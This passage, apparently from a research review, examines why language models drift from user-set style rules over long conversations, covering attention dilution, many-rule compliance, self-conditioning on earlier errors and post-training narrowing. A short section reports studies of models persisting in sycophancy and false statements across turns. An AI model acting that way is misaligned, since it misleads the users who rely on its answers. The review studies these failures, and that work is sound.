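The nearly flat pass rates are better evidence against dilution, though only over short distances. At turn 12, the four models for which Zhu and Yuan report token counts used between 1,700 and 2,000 tokens per reply, including the context. If turn 3 involved about a quarter as much text, the formula with r = 50 and b = 2 would put the rule's share of attention at roughly 47% at turn 3 and 17% at turn 12. The average pass rate fell by less than one point between those turns. Compliance clearly isn't proportional to attention share calculated this way, but the main test provides no evidence about contexts of 20,000 tokens.

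Zhu and Yuan's remedy doesn't settle the question either. Structured State Anchoring restates the rule in a labelled block at every turn, rewrites it as a condition that software can check, and lets the model try again up to twice if the reply fails. At turn 12, it raised Claude's pass rate from 88% to 96% and Gemini's from 54% to 78%, compared with 66% for Gemini with a plain reminder. According to Zhu and Yuan, restating the rule accounted for 62% of the compliance that the full method recovered. They take this as a sign that the models had retained the rule but had trouble applying it to the text they were writing. But restating the rule should also help if the cause is dilution, since each restatement adds rule tokens and puts some of them close to the new reply.

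The method can also make a model keep following a rule that no longer applies. Zhu and Yuan tested 35 cases in which the user had changed or cancelled the rule. Given only the conversation, the models followed the old rule once. They followed it 26 times when the block still contained it, and never when the block contained the new rule. Anyone who used this method for the verse form would have to update the block as soon as the user and the model agreed to allow two colour words per line.

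### Realistic rules over fifty turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer decline. They took rules from real chat logs, such as using no pronouns or always being snarky, and removed any that models tend to follow without being told. They simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, in which users with different jobs and interests asked everyday questions. Another model judged every reply. Ten of the eleven models tested had open weights, and several were small.

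Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last when the conversation had one rule from the start, and by 38% when it had three. It fell by 63% when the conversation began with one rule and two more were added later, although this figure compares one rule at the start with three at the end. The accuracy of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by up to 12% with one rule, 25% with three from the start and 40% when rules were added. In a check with known answers, the judge wrongly failed 11.5% of the replies that followed their rule, so the true accuracies are probably somewhat higher, but a constant error of this kind would not create a decline.

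Canaverde and colleagues did not ask the models to restate their rules, so the benchmark can't show whether a model forgot a rule or stopped applying it. When a conversation exceeded a model's maximum context, the software dropped the oldest text, which could have included a rule from the first turn. Dropped text can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell in a mixed condition, where rules were added or replaced at random. Every active rule in that condition had appeared within the previous 15 turns, yet average accuracy fell by 27%.

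In the most informative condition, a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Each time, accuracy on the new rule returned to about the level of the first turn, even at turn 41. Plain dilution doesn't predict this, because in the formula a rule's share depends on the length of the context and not on the rule's position. A rule introduced at turn 41 should therefore be weak from the start. One possible explanation is that heads score recent text more highly, which would give a new rule a large advantage that shrinks as the conversation continues.

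The recovery is also hard to explain if models simply copy their earlier replies. By turn 41, the context contained forty replies written without the new rule, yet the models followed it. But accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than after the first rule. The longer context could explain this, or those forty replies may have regained their influence once the new instruction was no longer recent.

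The conditions with several rules raise a similar difficulty. From turn 11, the models had three active rules whether they had received all three at the start or one every five turns. They did worse when they received the rules separately, even though two of the three were then more recent. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier rules or combining them with new ones. The replies written before the third rule was introduced may also act as bad examples, because they don't follow it.

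These conversations can't separate the effect of the amount of earlier text from the effect of its content, because both change with every turn. Separating them requires an experiment that either corrects the mistakes in the history without changing its length or pads the context with unrelated filler.

### Many rules at once

Models can also break rules in their first reply, before there is any conversation in which to forget them. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write a single text that followed between one and twelve rules. The rules included avoiding a letter, using an exact number of paragraphs and putting the sentences in alphabetical order. Programs checked every result. All the rules were in the prompt the model had just received, so distance from the rules could not explain the failures.

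On average, the chance of keeping any particular rule when there were k of them was close to

p(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each additional rule made all the others slightly less likely to hold. The formula gives a 56% chance of keeping any one rule when there are four, and 41% when there are eight. The chance of keeping every rule fell much faster, to 5.7% with eight rules. Even GPT-5.5, the strongest model, produced fully correct texts less than half the time once there were seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

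Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent because breaking one rule barely predicted breaking another, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of rules. But if eight rules were independent and each had a 41% chance of holding, all eight would hold less than 0.1% of the time, far below the observed 5.7%. Much of the gap probably comes from averaging over very different models and rules. GPT-5.5 passed 80% of all its checks and Kimi K2.6 only 16%, so a few strong models would account for most of the texts that followed all eight rules.

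Models had more trouble with rules they had to track throughout a text than with rules they could satisfy in one place. They usually included a required word, even when given many other rules, but often failed to avoid using the same word twice. Texts under the ban on repeated words earned an average of 79% in partial credit, but only 28% obeyed it completely. The models evidently understood the ban and followed it most of the time, but usually broke it at least once. This resembles the counting failures in StateTrack-Bench, except that here everything happened within one text.

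Asking the models to plan first made no consistent difference. Letting them check and revise their work, or giving them five attempts, raised the number of rules they could handle by at most two. The five attempts helped less than independent attempts would have, because a model that failed once tended to fail the same prompt again.

For the verse form, this means some poems will break a rule even if the model remembers all four perfectly. On Vasileva's fitted curve, the chance of satisfying four rules is about 23%, averaged over all the models. Her rules were often harder than naming a colour, and the best models did far better than the average. Because the number of rules stays at four, this is another source of errors but not of drift. In an invented world, by contrast, every chapter adds facts to keep consistent, although the contradictions in *Lost in Stories* did not become noticeably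 denser in longer stories.

### Why drift may level off

If every turn weakened a rule a little further, compliance would eventually disappear. *Drift No More?* argues that drift settles at a stable level instead. It measures drift as the divergence D_t between the tested model's next-token probabilities at turn t and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which also receives the original goal. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

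D_t = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

where q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to a possible next token y, and p(y) is the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it becomes large when the tested model favours tokens to which GPT-4.1 gives a low probability. The study then describes how drift changes from one turn to the next:

D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

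Here g is the systematic change, η_t is random variation and δ_t is the effect of a reminder. Drift levels off if g is positive when divergence is low and negative when it is high. In an invented example with g(D) = 2 − 0.5D and no noise or reminders, divergence rises from 0 to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, approaching 4. A reminder that reduces divergence by 1 point every turn would lower that level to 2. The downward pull could come from the rule itself, which is still in the context and may keep steering each new reply partway back.

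The study looked for this pattern in two settings. One was the rewriting task with conflicting style requests, which ran for eight turns. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. Divergence fluctuated in both settings but did not keep growing. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced the simulated customers' average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model, and raised a judge's ratings of how well they kept to their goals and profiles by 16% to 27%.

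The evidence for a force pulling the models back is much weaker. The study fitted a straight line relating the divergence at each turn to the change that followed, and treated a negative slope as a sign of such a force. But chance alone would also produce a negative slope. If the divergence at each turn varied randomly around a fixed average, independently of the turn before, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the slope would be about −1. For GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.1-70B, the slopes without reminders were −0.96 and −1.05. These results are consistent with a stable average, but they don't show that anything pulls the divergence back to it.

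The fits are also based on very few turns, and some of them conflict with the theory. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 with reminders, as predicted, but the slope with reminders was −2.4. Under the study's equation, a slope below −2 means each deviation grows and changes direction at the next turn, so the process would not settle. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the estimated level rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The direct comparison in the customer task is therefore better evidence than the fitted levels that reminders help.

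A model could reach a plateau without keeping its rules. The divergence measures distance from GPT-4.1, so it could stay constant while a model broke the same rule at every turn. Complete reversion would also look like a plateau, because a poem already in the default style can't move much closer to it. The flat averages in StateTrack-Bench are consistent with an early equilibrium, but Canaverde and colleagues' models kept losing accuracy over 50 turns, so some models either settle late or don't settle at all.

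### How much dilution explains

Attention dilution probably contributes when someone states a rule once and a lot of text follows. It would explain why restating the rule helps, and it is consistent with models reciting a rule they have just broken. But none of these studies measured both attention and compliance in the same current model, so the size of the effect is unknown. It may be small in a series of twenty short poems.

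Dilution can't explain the failures in Vasileva's test, where the rules had only just been stated, and it is an unlikely cause of the counting errors in StateTrack-Bench. Those look like failures to apply the rules. Such failures would produce a fairly steady error rate from the first poem onwards, and training the model to follow each rule more reliably should help more than improving its memory. Dilution also doesn't explain why a new rule works so well at turn 41, or why three rules are harder to follow when they arrive one at a time.

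The formula also leaves out the influence of the earlier poems, because it treats every token outside the rule as neutral filler. The thirteen poems before the fourteenth are examples of what a poem in this series looks like, so if the ninth has eight lines, it shows the model that a poem in the series can have eight lines.

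## Why does a model copy its own earlier outputs, mistakes included?

A model trained to predict text tends to continue it in the same way, mistakes included. The clearest evidence comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), in which models kept a running total over many turns. Wrong answers in the history made new wrong answers more likely, even when the number of turns stayed the same. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on style, so applying the result to poems requires some inference.

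### How copying works

Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to the token that comes next in a real text. Real texts tend to repeat their own patterns. If a page presents six recipes in the same layout, the seventh will probably have that layout too, and a writer who has misspelled a name twice will probably misspell it again. To predict these texts well, a model has to pick up both kinds of pattern from the context. Pretraining doesn't separate the patterns an author intended from those the author would have corrected.

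Researchers understand part of the mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a two-step circuit. An attention head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token's internal state. An induction head in a later layer then searches for tokens that came right after an earlier copy of the current token, and raises their probability.

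The first poem in the invented series has two lines that open with "A", one about a man and one about a green bin. Suppose the model starts another line with "A" and an induction head divides its attention evenly between the two matches, so "man" gets half. If the model then writes "man", two of the three matches lead to that word, so "man" will get two thirds of the attention the next time.

Olsson and colleagues' evidence was strongest for small models made only of attention layers and mostly correlational for larger ones. Some heads in larger models matched similar tokens as well as identical ones. These heads might help a model copy a sentence pattern, but it is unclear how much they contribute to something as diffuse as a flat tone.

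### Repetition that strengthens itself

Language models have long tended to get stuck repeating themselves. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces research on this back to 2018. Holtzman and colleagues brought the problem wide attention in 2020, when they showed that text became generic and repetitive if the software strongly favoured the most likely tokens. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem, but it returned with models that reason before they answer.

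Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and a related model with 32 billion looped in 37%. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops. At the start of a loop, the model's probabilities looked fairly normal, but with each repeat the model became more confident that the same text would continue.

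They reproduced this growing confidence in a small model trained on walks through a graph, in which a "reset" sent the walk back to its start. When one in a thousand training examples was an endless loop, the probability the model assigned to another reset climbed towards 1 as a loop went on. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant.

Bayes' rule shows how such rare examples can matter. Suppose that one text in a thousand repeats a phrase forever, while every other text repeats it with probability 0.3 at each opportunity. An ideal predictor starts by giving a repeat a 30% chance. After k repeats in a row, the odds that this is one of the endless texts have grown by a factor of (1/0.3)^k. The chance of another repeat is then 33% after three repeats, 71% after six and over 99% after ten. The predictor is right to treat repetition as evidence of more repetition, but when a model is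 writing, it has produced that evidence itself.

Loops can also start without copying. In another version of the graph task, the training examples were split evenly among several routes, yet the trained model kept taking the same one. The route it ranked first was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. The one it ranked second was the same on 60% of them, even though the model never took that route and so had no earlier choice of it to copy. A series of poems could repeat itself for a similar reason. If "light" appears in the sixth poem and again in the ninth, the model may be copying, or it may just tend to use the word, as all the models in Matthews and Hamilton's study did when they wrote each poem separately.

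### The arithmetic of small slips

Small slips add up even without copying. If a model follows each of the four verse rules 98% of the time, independently, the probability that a single poem follows all four rules is 0.98^4, about 92%. The probability that all twenty poems do is 0.98^80, about 20%.

Sinha and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate how long a task a model can complete without a mistake. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives

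H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.922 for each poem, H is about 8.6, so the chance of a perfect series falls below 50% at the ninth poem. Halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. If the model kept each rule 99% of the time instead of 98%, the chance would not fall below 50% until the eighteenth poem.

The formula assumes that p never changes. If one slip makes the next more likely, the chance of twenty flawless poems is still 20%, because it depends only on what happens before the first slip, but more of the poems after that slip will be flawed. If a poem has an 8% chance of a flaw after a flawless poem but a 70% chance after a flawed one, the share of flawed poems climbs towards 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.30), or about 21%, instead of staying at 8%.

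### The edited-history experiment

In Sinha and colleagues' task, the model receives a list assigning each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it is given one word, adds that word's number to the running total, and replies with only the new total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

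The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation continued, so p was not constant. The cause could have been the longer context or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them were wrong. The fifty-turn conversations in *SEQUOR* lacked this kind of control. With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length had some effect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

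A reply counted as correct if it made the right change to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying an old error forward didn't lower a model's score. Errors in the history still led to new ones. In principle, this scoring would also penalise a model that replaced a wrong total with the true one. But models answering without writing out their working could add only a handful of numbers at once, so few could have recalculated a hundred-turn total.

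Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with errors in them. The very large models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose. This is possibly because larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which helps when the earlier answers are right but hurts when they are wrong.

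Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and smaller windows worked better. But a running total is unusually well suited to this, because the latest total, unlike the latest chapter of a novel, sums up everything that came before. Asking models to check their previous total at every turn was less successful. It made the Gemma models more accurate at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed.

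Sinha and colleagues also examined failed attempts at more realistic tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable which step was a mistake.

Editing the history can also backfire when a model acts on something outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments establishing self-conditioning had no outside environment. If a model has saved a faulty word list for its invented language to a file, deleting the mistake from the conversation leaves the file wrong and removes a clue that it needs fixing.

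### Carrying one mistake forward

A model can become more error-prone in general or keep repeating one particular mistake. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested the second possibility more directly, mainly using Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. The model processed 400 short records one at a time. For each, it had to write a running count of the records, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. Serval scored these parts separately.

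The counter was perfect in all 8,000 steps of the basic test. Errors in copying codes and adding numbers stayed roughly steady, but errors in recognising duplicates became about nine times as frequent after step 200. Some of the additional errors were missed duplicates of codes last seen much earlier, and others were new codes mistaken for duplicates. The increase remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, although this left just five late errors on each of the two machines. Self-conditioning therefore probably doesn't fully explain errors late in a long task.

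Serval then added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own lines. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number, even though the original instruction was still in the context. Each new count followed the one in the line before, the same habit that had kept the counter right for thousands of steps.

A reminder of the true count before every message corrected the counter within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. In a separate test, irrelevant text before each message caused the counter to fail in 15 runs, and Serval gave one reminder after the first error in each run. The counter recovered for at least five steps in eight of those runs, but later went wrong again in four of the eight.

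Adding 1 to the previous number is close to pure copying, so the effect should be especially easy to find in this task. The same may be true of a poem's line count, because it is visible in every earlier poem. It is less obvious that an eight-line poem would also lead the model to leave out colour words, which would be an example of the more general decline that Sinha and colleagues found in arithmetic.

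### Does thinking prevent it?

Thinking largely prevented self-conditioning in the running-total task. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that these models have had further training that rewards correct answers over likely continuations. The second is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. The models' reasoning also did not refer back to their earlier answers. Prompting ordinary Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not give the same protection.

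Reasoning models solve a problem less reliably when the context contains a failed attempt at it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each before writing their own. The table shows the results on 13 fairly hard problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, with 16 answers to each problem.

| Model | Correct with no draft | With one wrong draft | With two wrong drafts |
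|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

The two strongest models lost only a few points of accuracy, and GPT-5 hardly changed on the 2024 contest when given one wrong draft. The weaker models lost much more. Accuracy still dropped on most tasks when the prompt said that the draft was wrong. In a number puzzle, solutions written after a wrong draft were structurally closer to that draft than solutions written without one.

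Most of the drafts came from other models, so this isn't strictly a test of self-copying. But when Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answers, its accuracy gradually declined. Taking a majority vote over independent attempts improved accuracy.

The two studies are compatible. In the running-total task, a thinking model could largely ignore its earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues told models to read the incorrect drafts. The fourteenth poem in a series is somewhere in between, because the poem is new but the model needs the earlier ones to know what the series is like.

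Being good at a task may only partly protect a model from the effects of its earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on individual problems with and without errors in earlier assistant turns. For Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between accuracy in the two conditions was 0.30 after two errors, 0.07 after five and about zero after ten. Its success on a problem in a clean context therefore barely predicted its success after ten errors. The correlation was much higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73), but these models were tested with only two errors and on a different set of problems.

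### Habits outside arithmetic

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, looked for similar persistence in refusals, false statements and sycophancy, which is a tendency to go along with the user's opinion. For each behaviour, they calculated

T = P(present | present before) + P(absent | absent before)

where "before" means the previous turn. T is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. For the invented series in which a flawed poem has a 70% chance of following another, it would be 0.70 + 0.92 = 1.62. Across three open models, one of them with thinking turned on, the average was 1.31. Refusal was the most persistent, at nearly 1.6, and false statements the least, at about 1.1. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.99 and 1.40 on false statements and sycophancy.

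These figures probably overstate the influence of earlier turns, because Simhi and colleagues ordered the questions so that neighbouring ones were similar. A model that refuses one question about poisons would probably refuse the next even in a new chat. A more careful test with Llama 3.1 8B kept the question the same and compared cases where the previous turn had gone differently. The two probabilities then add up to between 1.03 and 1.20, so the previous turn seems to matter, but much less than the average of 1.31 suggests.

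Simhi and colleagues call this persistence a "geometric trap". The more a behaviour persisted, the larger the angle tended to be between the model's average internal states with and without it (a rank correlation of 0.78). But when they shuffled the questions, persistence weakened while the angles stayed about the same, so a large angle is not enough to keep a model in a habit.

### From arithmetic to style

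Some evidence suggests that models copy their conversation partner's sentence structure. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave 17 versions of the same model different ways of speaking and paired them up to discuss what makes a good day. They tested whether grammatical patterns in the second half of a conversation were more likely to have appeared in the partner's first half than in the first halves of unrelated conversations. For GPT-4o, being in the same conversation raised the odds of a match by about 22% for a pattern of average frequency, compared with about 26% in human telephone calls. Llama-3-8B also adapted, but the study's table and text report different effect sizes.

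Two models that both slid towards the same default style would also become more alike, but this would raise the number of matches between unrelated conversations too, so it can't easily explain the difference. The result shows that grammar can spread through the context without any instruction. It doesn't show how strongly a model copies itself, because Kandra and colleagues excluded matches with a speaker's own earlier sentences. They also discarded 12 of the 136 GPT-4o conversations because these ended in repeating patterns.

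Sinha and colleagues came across a more direct example while setting up their experiment. They told models to think step by step and included worked examples in the prompt, but kept only the final answers in the conversation history. After a few turns, the models stopped writing out their reasoning and gave only answers, following the format of their earlier replies instead of the explicit instruction.

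In the invented verse form, copying should help at first, because each new flat poem adds another example of the tone. But the model would copy a mistake in the same way, and it could also overuse a good device. Opening the first poem with "Grey" worked well because the word returned in the last line. If the sixth poem also opens with "Grey", the context contains two examples, and by the ninth the model may treat the opening as part of the form.

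Thinking would probably protect the line count better than the tone. A model can reread the rule and count seven lines regardless of how long the earlier poems were, just as it can look up a number in the list regardless of its earlier totals. But its only reference for the tone is the earlier poems.

Copying does not explain why the fourteenth poem begins "Silver light whispers over our street". If the thirteen poems before it were flat, copying alone should have produced another flat one.

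## Why does an unusual style slide back towards a familiar one?

Post-training narrows the range of text a model is likely to write, and the resulting default style competes with the style set by the earlier poems. Raters who prefer familiar wording probably cause some of the narrowing. But in the Olmo 3 models, which researchers have followed stage by stage, most of it happened before training on raters' preferences, while the models were learning to imitate example answers. How a narrow default leads to a gradual slide is less clear, because much of the evidence on repeated outputs comes from pictures and debates rather than poems.

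When people say that models drift towards "safer" writing, they can mean text that is statistically typical or text that is cautious. Lines about silver light are typical of model poetry, whereas a reply that softens criticism or adds a warning is cautious. The fourteenth poem in the invented series became more typical, but caution can't explain the change, because a line about grey buses wouldn't offend anyone.

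### A taste for familiar text

Post-training usually starts with imitation, in which a base model (one that has only been pretrained) learns to reproduce example answers. It often continues with preference training, in which raters compare answers to the same prompt and the model learns to write more like the ones they chose. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference training narrows a model's output because raters favour familiar text. The paper cites psychology research that found people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text truer and better when it is easy to process.

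Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward for an answer as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here x is the context, y is a possible answer and r_true is the answer's real quality. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives the answer, which is a proxy for how familiar the answer is, and α is how strongly the raters prefer familiar text.

Training then looks for new probabilities π that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. It maximises

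average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities and β sets the cost of moving away. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution step by step. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, gives

log π(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β + constant

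Without the bias, two equally good answers keep the same odds as in the base model. With it, the reward also contains log π_ref, so familiarity counts a second time:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Suppose a base model gives two equally good phrasings probabilities of 60% and 40%. If α is three times β, the exponent is 4. The odds become 0.6^4 to 0.4^4, which gives probabilities of 84% and 16%. With an exponent of 8, the first phrasing would reach 96%. This effect matters most in tasks like poetry, where many lines are about equally good and a slight bias towards familiar wording can decide between them.

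### How strong is the bias?

Zhang and colleagues estimated α using answers that raters had scored separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more familiar answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more familiar than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness score than an answer one standard deviation less familiar than its rival.

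Some of the measured bias could be a preference for quality, though. Of two equally correct answers, the clearer and better organised one may be both more probable and more helpful.

The estimates also don't fit directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity as the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. In a poem of 80 tokens the total is 80 times the average, so α would have to be about 0.007. With a β of 0.1, for example, the exponent would be 1.07 instead of 4, and two options with probabilities of 60% and 40% would shift only to 61% and 39%. But small advantages add up over a whole poem. If one poem's tokens were on average 1.65 times as probable as a rival's, training would multiply its odds against the rival by about 17. The measured bias therefore seems too weak to make a model settle on one phrase, but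 strong enough to favour conventional poems.

In a second test, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, across four sets of preference data. This test is less informative because it didn't hold quality constant, and in one of the four sets GPT-4 had made the choices instead of people.

As a remedy, *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for several answers together with their probabilities. When ten models continued existing poems, the average diversity score was 21.9 out of 100 with this method, compared with 11.4 with separate requests. The models could evidently still write more varied poems. However, the method could work whatever had caused the narrowing, so its success doesn't identify the cause. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that the method did no better than asking a model for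 all the answers it could produce.

In another condition of the same experiment, much like the invented series, the user kept asking for another poem in one conversation. Diversity was 14.9, slightly higher than with separate requests. Having earlier poems in the context doesn't necessarily make new ones more alike, at least when the user asks for something different each time.

### Narrowing without raters

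Models lose much of their variety before they are trained on preference data, so that data cannot be the whole cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

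| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Think version learned to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think version as it was after this imitation training, then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the examples matters more than the training method. This is plausible, but the two versions differ in other ways, and both have only 7 billion parameters.

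Typicality bias could still contribute indirectly. The models that wrote the examples had been through post-training, so their answers may already have reflected raters' tastes. But imitation doesn't necessarily make a model's output less varied. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models start out more varied than the text they are supposed to match, and fine-tuning can bring a model closer to that text whether it starts out too varied or not varied enough.

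The results for short stories are the most relevant to an invented style. Sixteen stories by the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the Think and Instruct versions. A judge model chose the Think and Instruct stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons. Developers therefore have a good reason to accept some loss of variety.

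The Think version's stories grew more alike in meaning even as their wording became more varied. Its score for variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, though part of that increase may have come from the low temperature used in the tests, which can make base models repeat themselves. Still, someone who only counts repeated phrases could fail to notice that a series of poems makes the same few points in new words.

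Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety without any human preference for familiar text. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very simple models, which predict each token from only the one before, with a reward that checked whether a text was valid. Training from eight random starting models produced almost entirely valid text with almost no variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the usual goal of maximising average reward, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability so that common outcomes don't keep becoming more likely. These may be additional causes, but RL-Zero's 93% suggests that reinforcement learning alone need not remove much variety from a language model.

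### How a default could become a slide

These measurements all concern answers to a single prompt. They explain why a model has a narrow default, but not why the fourteenth poem in a series would be closer to that default than the second.

Taken literally, the typicality formula implies that the bias should help preserve an unusual style instead of pulling it back towards a familiar one. The probability π_ref(y | x) depends on the context, so after thirteen flat poems a base model should assign a high probability to another flat one. If it gave the flat tone a probability of 80%, an exponent of 4 would raise that to 99.6%.

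One possible explanation is that "familiar" means familiar for poems in general. Raters mostly judge answers to ordinary requests, and few training examples are likely to come late in a long series of poems in an invented form. A model could therefore learn a general habit of writing about silver light and keep doing so in contexts where a base model would not.

The context may also sometimes fail to settle the tone. Suppose the user asks for a poem about a street at night, and the base model gives a warm tone a probability of 55%. An exponent of 4 raises that to 69%. If the resulting poem is warm, the next may start from 70% and end up at 97%. The flat tone would then hold for a while and give way quickly once copying began to favour the default. No study seems to have tested whether invented styles fade gradually or collapse like this.

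*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* is still the best direct evidence that text styles revert. In it, cold and sarcastic styles converged with each model's default over a conversation. The paper establishes the direction of the change but doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Pictures and captions in a loop

How fast a style slides should also depend on how much earlier text the model can see. Suppose each new poem copies the tone of earlier poems but moves 5% of the way to the model's default tone. If the model sees only the previous poem, the fourteenth keeps 0.95^13, or about 51%, of the first poem's distance from the default. If it copies the average of all the earlier poems, the fourteenth keeps about 85%, because the first poem is still part of that average. Removing the oldest poems from a long context should therefore speed up the slide.

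*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) reports convergence in a system where each step receives only the previous output. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a text prompt, LLaVA described the picture in 50 words or fewer, and that description became the next prompt. The researchers began with 100 prompts that a search program had chosen to be as different as possible, and ran each at seven temperatures for 100 rounds.

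One run started with a prime minister studying strategy documents before a military action. It moved on to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and ended with a luxurious red room. Many other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music". The amount that each description differed from the last levelled off after about 20 rounds, and higher temperatures didn't prevent the convergence.

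Their figure of twelve motifs is less precise than it sounds. An algorithm sorted the 700 final descriptions into groups, and a rule of thumb set the number of groups. Such an algorithm will divide any collection, even one without natural types, and some of the groups are broad, such as "sports and action imagery". When the researchers analysed each temperature separately, the same rule gave between 14 and 20 groups.

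The loop also lost information in every round. Fifty words can't describe a whole picture, so the image model had to fill in the rest with details it tends to produce. LLaVA was instructed to describe each image in "vivid, artistic terms", which may have encouraged dramatic lighting and grand interiors. None of the models was given a rule to follow or a reason to preserve the original scene.

Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with four image models and four captioning models, running each combination 40 times. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much descriptions changed between rounds, compared with 0.2% for the image model. Most of the variation came from neither choice.

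In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, a news item about the study, Hintze attributes the motifs largely to what people take pictures of. On this explanation, the motifs come from the training data and could arise without raters. Some loops that ran for up to 1,000 rounds kept one motif for hundreds of rounds and then switched to another generic one, so a long-lasting motif isn't necessarily permanent.

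### Models talking to themselves

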